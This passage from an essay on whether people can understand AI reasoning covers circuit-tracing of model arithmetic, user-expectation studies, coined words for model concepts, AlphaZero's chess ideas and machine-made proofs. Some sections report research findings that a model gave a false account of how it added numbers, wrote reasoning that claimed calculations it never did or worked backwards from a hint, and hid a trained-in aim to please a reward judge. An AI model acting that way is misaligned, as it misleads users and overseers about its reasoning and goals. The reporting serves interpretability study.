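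To explain a particular answer, the researchers draw a graph of how the active features influence one another. The strength of each link is the activity of its source feature multiplied by the weight of the connection. They remove the weakest links and group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, which might work differently from the original model, so the researchers test the graph's predictions on the original. They suppress a group of features and check whether the answer changes as predicted. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern because two numbers ending in 6 would give a last digit of 2.

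Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for adding a 6 and a 9 are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to give the publication year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the features for adding two 9s, the model's answer changed to 1998.

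Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. By a standard measure, the substitute's error in reproducing the neurons' output was about 22%. The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words. For example, when the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945, but the graph showed little more than that it chose B because B was the correct option.

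The addition result is better supported than most, because the results of the suppression tests largely matched the graph and other researchers had found similar combinations of shortcuts in other models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have also rebuilt the tracing method for models that anyone can download.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found another unfamiliar way of adding in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which gives the remainder after division by a different number. The research company Goodfire uses 17 as an example in its summary of the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. 17 is at position 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10 and 17 on the circle for 100. To add two numbers, the model adds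 their positions on each circle separately.

The model does the same with dates. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it also represents the months in a circle of twelve and could have moved six places around it. A researcher who found the circle and looked no further could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model uses it to do the calculation.

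Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, that help with ordinary sums and with sums involving months and days. The researchers could change the model's answer by moving its positions on the circles, but only by making the signals many times stronger than normal. Goodfire therefore describes the account as incomplete.

### People misreport their thinking too

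People also give inaccurate explanations of their own choices, so an inaccurate explanation doesn't prove that a mind is alien. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and when the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, almost all of them said no. They seem to have worked out why a person might prefer a pair of stockings and offered that as their own reason.

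The model's account of its sum accurately describes how a person would add 36 and 59. If the assistant is a character that the network simulates, as Marks and colleagues suggest, that character would say it carried the 1 however the network did the sum.

The model's false explanation, unlike the shoppers', was about the kind of steps that people report best. Someone who says they carried the 1 probably did, because people do such sums in deliberate steps that they can remember. They are much worse at explaining how a preference formed, or how they recalled that 6 plus 9 is 15.

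A false account of a method can also lead to false predictions. Anyone who believed the model's account would expect it to make mistakes like a child who forgets to carry the 1 and gets 85. When the researchers disturbed the last-digit path, the model answered 98.

Fluent human language is therefore poor evidence that a model works as people do, but it isn't evidence that the model works differently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which Claude wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it". Claude had "rabbit" and "habit" ready as possible rhymes before it began the line, although the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A human poet might well plan a couplet in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues found such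 planning in about half of the poems they examined.

### What users expect from a model

Most users will never see a record of how a model computes its answers. They guess what else it can do from the answers they see, much as they would with a new colleague.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, covering 79 kinds of task. When they paired questions at random, participants usually kept their original estimate. When participants did change their estimates, they did so consistently enough for a program to predict the changes fairly well. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry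 would affect how people expected the model to do on metabolism, but that a right answer about a sitcom would not affect how they expected it to do on arithmetic.

The researchers then used this program to stand in for people and tested eight models, the most capable of which was GPT-4. They scored each question as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the person's confidence that it would, and α sets how much the wrong answers count. GPT-4 scored highest with α at 1 but lowest with α at 99, which suits someone who would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly. It got more questions right than the other models, but its good answers made people too confident about the questions it got wrong.

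At that level the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all of these models are now old. The kind of mistake Llama-2 made is still instructive, because the model worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which few people would expect of an economist.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) looked at one reason for such misjudgements. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%. The problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT, but other participants expected it to do worse on them, though only about half as strongly as they expected this of a randomly chosen person.

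In another experiment, people got 78% of one set of problems right and 23% of a harder set, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI and saw the result each time. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard set. However, 34% of participants ended up giving it both sets when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a human-like appearance seems to have encouraged people to assume that an AI good at hard problems must be good at easy ones.

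People can also reject a useful system because its mistakes are unlike theirs. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some wrong answers from a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. They illustrate the types of error with two useless answers to a hypothetical question about which brand of car seat to buy. The more reasonable answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and the stranger one recommends a brand of baby food. Of the parents who saw the more reasonable type of error, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger type.

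In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They then adjusted to new evidence about half as fast as they should have under probability theory. Some carry-over is reasonable because the system was the same each time. But its accuracy differed between tasks, so slow adjustment could leave people with the wrong expectations for a while.

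Not every study finds that people expect human-like patterns. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on either the simplest or the most complicated of ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, but whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people could learn the pattern even when it was unlike a human one, because it was easy to see in both cases.

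As Anthis and colleagues point out, people readily use calculators, although a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. People don't need a tool to resemble them if they know what it is good at. This is harder to learn about a chatbot, because it can do so many things and because it talks like a person, so people think they already know its abilities.

### Words for concepts that only one side has

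A model might also use concepts for which human language has no words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for them. These concepts might include whatever pattern led the program AlphaGo to its surprising 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Even when humans and machines appear to share a concept, their versions may differ. The paper therefore recommends giving a machine's version of "sentiment" its own name, so that researchers don't assume it matches theirs.

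Cappelen and Dever also suggested introducing words for alien content, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried it on a real model. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. To teach the model a new word, the researchers add an embedding for it and write requests that contain it. Each request comes with a response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then looks for the embedding E that minimises

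the average of L(x, y₁, y₂) over all the examples

where x is the request, y₁ is the fitting response, y₂ is the other one, and L is a penalty that gets smaller as the model comes to favour y₁ over y₂. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In one demonstration, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Google's model Gemma never gave an answer of the right length to the test questions when the request used "ensure", but it often did when the request used the new word.

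The researchers used another new word to ask for variety. When they told Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9 without this word, it nearly always gave 5 or 7, so 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a number chosen at random. Random guessing has a 69% chance after 10 guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

Both of these words convey a human concept to the model. To convey one of the model's concepts to people, the researchers had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a word on the ones it rated highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused, as it might refuse a dangerous request. On average, Gemma rated the "good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.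 This reveals something about its standards, but people could already say in plain English that it gives refusals low marks.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between M and H will widen, so people will still need new words. They expect models to keep reacting in ways people can't make sense of. For example, changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change the response. They add that superhuman machines will, by definition, do things that people don't know how to do. Others expect the need for new words to disappear, because the overlap between M and H has grown rapidly as models have become larger and gone from barely writing a coherent paragraph to writing good poetry and code.

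People can often understand a solution that they could never have found, so a machine's greater ability doesn't prove that it has concepts they lack. Separately trained networks agree about broad categories but differ in the details, so that evidence doesn't settle the question either.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later tested such words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), training them for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and one-sentence answers. On average, the words moved a small version of Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. The word for long answers worked least well, moving the model 36% of the way.

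The researchers also asked Gemma what the new words meant. It could often describe them, although its training had included no definitions. To check a description, the researchers substituted it for the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. On average, the longer descriptions moved Gemma 83% of the way to the behavior the new word produced. This is a practical way to test a model's descriptions of itself without tracing its internal computation, but it shows only that a description has the right effect.

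Some descriptions worked even though they made little sense to people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, it gave "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" then cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4, so the two models share this odd use of "lack".

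Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words outperformed a common method of retraining when both used the same data and settings. When asked about a new word, their model occasionally made up further words. In *Concept Tokens* (2026), a new word trained on an article about the Austral Tower, a fictional landmark in Montevideo, led the model to write coherently about a famous tower in that city, but the model often got the names, dates and height wrong. New words seem better at pointing a model towards a topic than at storing facts about it.

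Most of these words have helped people control models in ways they could already describe. The chess concepts that grandmasters have studied are a better test of whether people can learn something new from a machine.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can use each written step in the next one, as a person does in long division on paper, so the text can be part of the calculation, unlike an explanation written after the answer.

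When Claude solved a problem that required the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the internal computation that Anthropic's researchers observed, including an intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. On a harder problem, which required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation when the researchers could find no trace of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

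These few cases from one model show that written reasoning can look equally convincing whether or not it is misleading, but they don't show how often it misleads. The false reasoning appeared where the model couldn't easily do the problem, which is where a reader is most likely to need the explanation.

A separate experiment suggests that looking inside a model can reveal things its answers leave out. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude to satisfy an automated judge's odd preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. The model tended not to reveal this aim when asked directly, but the researchers could find features for the judge's preferences inside it. In one test by Lindsey and colleagues, the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, but it changed its answer to vegetables when they strongly suppressed those features.

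Such checks are slow. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand a trace for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words. A reader can still check whether each written step follows from the last, even if the model found its answer some other way. That may be all that matters for a mathematical proof, but it is less help to a patient who wants to know why a model recommended one treatment over another.

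## AlphaZero's chess and machine-made proofs: what people can learn from stronger systems

If a system becomes far more capable than people, they may be unable to understand its reasons even when it reports them honestly. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that this will be true of some decisions by advanced AI. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a fully accurate explanation. These definitions describe nearly the same problem, the first in terms of the machine giving the explanation and the second in terms of the person receiving it.

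Yampolskiy thinks unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence, including people, who can't explain how they recognise a face. If he is right, giving a superintelligence a human cognitive architecture would not make it fully understandable.

### Too simple, too long or too complex

Some explanations fail because they leave out too much. Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. An explanation that listed every fact and every weight in the network would only be a copy of the network, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. The applicant could follow an explanation that gave only the two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and the two alone might have led to a different decision. Parents do something similar when they tell a small child that a stork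 brings babies. Yampolskiy worries that an advanced AI could give adults explanations that are equally false but very convincing.

Other explanations are accurate but too long for anyone to check. In Yampolskiy's example of an ideal explanation, a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. The proof has to cover every possible reply, and the opponent replies 11 times before the mate. If there are two possible replies each time, the proof has 2¹¹ = 2,048 lines, which a patient player could check, but with 30 it has nearly 18 quadrillion.

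An explanation could also be too complex for people to understand, whatever its length. Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence would have a harder time explaining some of its decisions to the smartest human than a scientist would have teaching quantum physics to a four-year-old raised by wolves. He suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other, and it isn't clear how to assign one to a concept.

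Yampolskiy also argues mathematically that some decisions can't be explained both briefly and accurately. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no code can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same is true at every length. If each decision corresponds to a long string, some decisions have no shorter description that keeps all the information.

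This is correct, but it has little bearing on the decisions a trained system makes. A network that does well on cases it has never seen must have picked up regularities, which allow a shorter description. An explanation can also rely on what the listener already knows. "The knight is pinned" may be all a chess player needs to hear, although it means nothing to someone who has never played.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

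AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether it had learned anything that people didn't know, and whether people could learn it too. They taught this knowledge through examples, so they didn't need to coin new words for it.

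AlphaZero's neural network evaluates a position by estimating which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue, then selects a line of play. The researchers chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero selected different moves, because the difference probably reflected something difficult that the program had learned late. In each position, they compared the line the search selected with lines it had explored and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the choice.

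To find it, they looked at the network's internal activity. At the layer they relied on most, the network represents each position by 16,384 numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on. A concept is a list of weights, v₁, v₂ and so on, which gives each position a score:

score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

The weights must make the preferred line score higher than the rejected lines at every step, or lower if the plan works by preventing something. Many sets of weights meet this requirement, so the researchers choose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

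Suppose there were only three numbers instead of 16,384. On the preferred line they are (2, 5, 1) and then (4, 6, 3), and on a rejected line they are (2, 3, 1) and then (5, 2, 3). Only the middle number is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so the weights (0, 1, 0) select that number. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and a position scores higher the further its activity lies in that direction.

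Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For strategic themes, the weights ranked 92% of new examples correctly. When the researchers pushed the network's activity slightly in the direction of a theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, which is good evidence that the network uses these directions to choose moves.

Most of the new candidates were unsuitable for teaching. Some were already familiar to people, and others applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, the researchers used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move less than 20% of the time. They trained it on positions that illustrated a candidate concept and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that it was learning the concept and not just getting better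 at chess in general. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

To see whether the rest were new, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

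Both sets of activity in the novelty test came from AlphaZero's network, so the test shows that a concept is less typical of the positions in human games, but not that it is unknown to humans. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get to use it.

### Four grandmasters take the test

Four grandmasters took part in the study, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, a level only a few dozen players in the world have reached. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero would have chosen it.

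| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one improved by only a single puzzle. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied, so the final puzzles may also have been easier than the first.

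The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. All four players studied AlphaZero's lines for the concepts they were tested on. They might have improved as much by studying any dozen of its surprising moves, because they would have learned that the obvious move was usually wrong. The researchers had ruled out a similar explanation for the student network by training it on random positions, but they did not run an equivalent test with the players.

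The scores measure whether players can predict AlphaZero's move, which isn't quite the same as understanding it. They may also understate what the players learned, because in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The notes are therefore as informative as the scores.

### The bishop that went to g5

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural square, while AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. If Black does, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that the black pawn is on h6.

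That pawn makes a great difference a few moves later. In one line that AlphaZero considered, Black castles, so the pawn now helps shelter the king. The players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, and when the bishop takes the queen, White recaptures.

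A queen is normally worth more than a knight and a bishop. Unlike the sacrifice in Yampolskiy's example, this one does not lead to a forced checkmate. White continues to bring out pieces, and the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable. According to Schut and colleagues, White has the advantage with the pawn there but would be losing without it.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained in ordinary chess terms that the bishop move was clever because it provoked the pawn's advance, which weakened one of Black's plans and gave White's pawns something to attack. This explanation leaves out nearly everything AlphaZero calculated, but it isn't false, and it suggests what to look for in other positions. The grandmaster had missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles for this concept, but found it in two of the four new ones. In one of those, the right move was again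 a bishop move, which forced a black rook into passive defence before White began to play on the other side of the board.

Another concept, giving up material to gain space, was harder to teach. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept but missed its move in a new one afterwards. The grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that tried to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there. It also left its own king in the centre, although chess players learn early to bring the king to safety.

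Grandmasters already knew these ideas, such as provoking pawns, gaining space and sacrificing queens, but were surprised by where AlphaZero used them. Schut and colleagues speculate that human players' rules of thumb direct their attention to some ideas and away from others, while AlphaZero has no such habits. This explanation fits the examples.

AlphaZero learned chess very differently from the grandmasters and works differently from a human mind, yet the grandmasters could explain some of its ideas. They and AlphaZero shared the board, the rules and the aim of winning. A superintelligence working outside a game might share much less with the people trying to learn from it.

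### Proved, checked and understood

Mathematics ought to be well suited to explanation, because a proof is a complete account of why something is true. But in 2026, AI systems produced proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the collection covered 372 problems, of which the model solved 63% completely and another 27% in special cases.

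A computer can check a proof that no one yet understands. This is often done in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies that every step follows from the ones before. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Such a certificate is excellent evidence that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians had in mind.

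The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. If someone wrote "differ by at most 2" in Lean and forgot to require two different primes, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because each prime could be paired with itself. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. People still need to understand the problem to check a proof by computer, even if they don't understand the proof.

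It is harder to define what understanding adds. In *A living scientific record*, Gubinelli (2026), a mathematician at Oxford, writes that a mathematical fact, however certain, is not yet human understanding. He describes how the same theorem appears in the paper that proved it, a lecture on why it is true and a counterexample that shows where it stops holding. Understanding a subject means being able to move between such accounts. He thinks the most important work now is what he calls distillation, which means finding the idea that makes a result seem natural and putting it in a form that people can check and pass on.

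### How experts came to understand the Aaronson–Ambainis proof

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture provides a good example, because people have taken its proof through all these stages. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed it in 2008. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each either 0 or 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

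f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 if x₂ is 1 and has no effect if x₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02, and the same goes for x₂.

The conjecture is that if the polynomial has degree d, stays between 0 and 1 and has variance v, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are.

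This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can read an influential bit, then find and read another, and continue until the remaining bits hardly affect the result. It can then estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. For yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer therefore can't usually work with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs.

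Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a company, ran a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who had proved a special case that August, then read the proof and told PSI that it brings several lines of earlier work together "in a rather magical way".

In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) give their own account of the proof, organising it into four main steps and relating each one to earlier mathematics. To bring out the main ideas, they accept weaker exponents than the original proof achieves. This means they guarantee a smaller influence for the influential bit, but one that is still large enough to prove the conjecture. Yampolskiy's mortgage example doesn't allow for the possibility that simplifying an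 argument can make its result weaker without making it false.

Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models while working on their account. One machine helped people understand what another had produced, much as the Saturnians translate for the Plutonians in the imagined case. Mathematicians are better off than the English speakers in that story because they can check each step of the explanation themselves.

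In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says he has not yet understood the proof of the conjecture he co-authored. He believes it because Lean certified it and human experts have understood it, and he adds that he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Most people will be in the same position with most machine-made proofs, as they already are with most human ones.

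A proof can also seem understandable and be wrong. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the same conjecture. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, wrote that their 19-page paper looked very approachable and clear, though he had not yet studied it carefully. The proof turned out to be wrong. The machine's proof was harder to follow at first, but there was much better reason to believe it.

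Experts can understand a proof they had not managed to find. In 2019, Hao Huang proved another well-known conjecture with a very short argument that had eluded other researchers for decades. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that finding this proof was hundreds of thousands or even millions of times harder than fully understanding it. Yampolskiy also accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, though he thinks both could be beyond the smartest human.

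### Whether machine proofs will stay readable

The mathematical models have an advantage over AlphaZero as teachers because they learned from human mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to the October release. In it, Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems he considered extremely different. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", but they used an idea that he and his colleagues already understood.

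This may not last. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) describes working with a colleague since 2014 on calculations in an unwieldy framework. Because the calculations were hard, the two kept improving the framework and eventually found an approach that looks obvious in hindsight. The mathematician is sure that a current AI model would "just grind out an answer" in the old framework, and can easily imagine it missing the simpler approach because it didn't need one.

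People look for simple ideas partly because they can't handle complicated ones. A system that can handle them has less reason to look, so stronger systems may write less readable proofs. Minsky would reply that every intelligence has limited time and memory, but a superintelligence could have so much of both that an argument it considered short would be too long for a person to read. People could ask it for a simpler version, as they would ask a colleague, but one might not exist.

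Very long proofs can sometimes be understood, at least in part. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. People can understand why checking those configurations is enough to prove the theorem and leave the checking to the computer. Blanc and colleagues' account is about 27 pages long, so it doesn't show whether people could do the same for a machine-made proof thousands of times longer. Gubinelli expects machines to produce "gigantic formal proofs" and doesn't think their certainty can replace understanding.

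### "Raw research data"

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics. One settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to try to understand the results. The experts recommended a different way of releasing each result. OpenAI had already promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI results and to write future papers more clearly.

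The phrase "raw research data" aptly describes a proof that nobody yet understands. It also implies that the company's job is to produce results and mathematicians' job is to make sense of them. Some mathematicians had objected to this division of labour after the earlier release. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes a statement in which the Association for Human Mathematics complains that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson disagrees with the statement but thinks human understanding should stay at the centre of mathematics. He is sure that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do many other things.

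In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that people should protect their ability to understand and explore mathematics rather than a supply of unsolved problems. This seems right about understanding, because a problem doesn't become harder to understand when a machine solves it, and people usually learn mathematics by studying results that someone else found first.

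Other critics objected to how little OpenAI revealed about its methods. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained the day after the October release that outsiders knew nothing about the system's architecture, its training or how often it failed. He thought it might be either a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can check the answers. His complaint about failures was too strong, since Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. But they also note that OpenAI published summaries of its attempts for only ten of the results. A month later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) said the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

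The experts who understand the Aaronson–Ambainis proof know why the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof or what the model would do with a different kind of task. A mathematician doesn't need to know this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it, but it is a serious gap for anyone trying to understand the system. AlphaZero's concepts, by contrast, came from inside the program, so the grandmasters learned something about how it chooses its moves.

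### How much of Yampolskiy's argument survives

The evidence is strongest against the claim that a superhuman system's reasons would be too complex to grasp. People have understood a queen sacrifice that a grandmaster missed and a proof that had eluded experts for about 18 years. But Schut and colleagues chose concepts that were easy to teach to another network, so their study could not have found an idea that nobody can learn. The people who learned from these systems were also among the best in the world in their fields. These cases therefore show only that some experts can understand the machine, and everyone else may have to trust their account.

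The choice between accuracy and simplicity is also less strict than Yampolskiy suggests. Blanc and colleagues' account is simpler than the original proof and still correct. In the mortgage example, the bank could truthfully tell an applicant that the loan would have been approved with £5,000 more in income. That leaves out most of the calculation but is accurate and useful to the applicant. The difficulty remains for decisions that depend on many small factors, none of which would have changed the outcome alone. It also remains for anyone who requires a complete explanation, as Yampolskiy does in his definitions, though people rarely meet that standard when they explain themselves to one another.

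These cases hardly address the problem of length. A computer can check a proof that is too long to read, but people then learn only that it is correct, not why. Even if each proof is readable, 372 of them may be too many to survey. After the Aaronson–Ambainis result, Aaronson wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest everything the machines had solved. Machines can help write explanations, but people still need time to understand them. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports fears that AI will reduce the value of graduate study in mathematics. If fewer people train as mathematicians, even short proofs may go unread.

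## Deep Blue: predicting the win without predicting the moves

Even after studying AlphaZero's lines, the four grandmasters predicted its move in fewer than half of the new puzzles. Yet any of them could have said beforehand who would win a match against it. People can often tell what a more capable system will achieve without knowing how. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

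Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, by 4–2. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott recalls telling his students after that match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. An improved Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997, by 3.5–2.5 according to the university lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Arbital, which uses Deep Blue as its main example, wrongly dates the victory to 1996.

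### Why nobody could predict every move

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's move in any position could play Kasparov as well as Deep Blue did by making the predicted moves. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, therefore can't predict all its moves.

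The principle takes its name from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can write that a genius found a brilliant solution, but can't write out a solution that only a genius could find.

Some of Deep Blue's moves are still predictable. If its king is in check and it has only one legal move, a beginner can predict that move. A player slightly weaker than Deep Blue might predict most of its moves and lose because of the rest. An essay on the Future of Life Institute's website compares modern chess programs with early ones, which had habits that people could learn, such as moving the queen a lot. As programs improved, describing them by such habits stopped being useful. A master watching a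 modern program can do no better than guess the best move and expect the program to play it.

### Why the result is predictable anyway

In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would predict the best move he could see, whichever of them was playing. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, so he predicts that Kasparov will win, which could turn out to be false.

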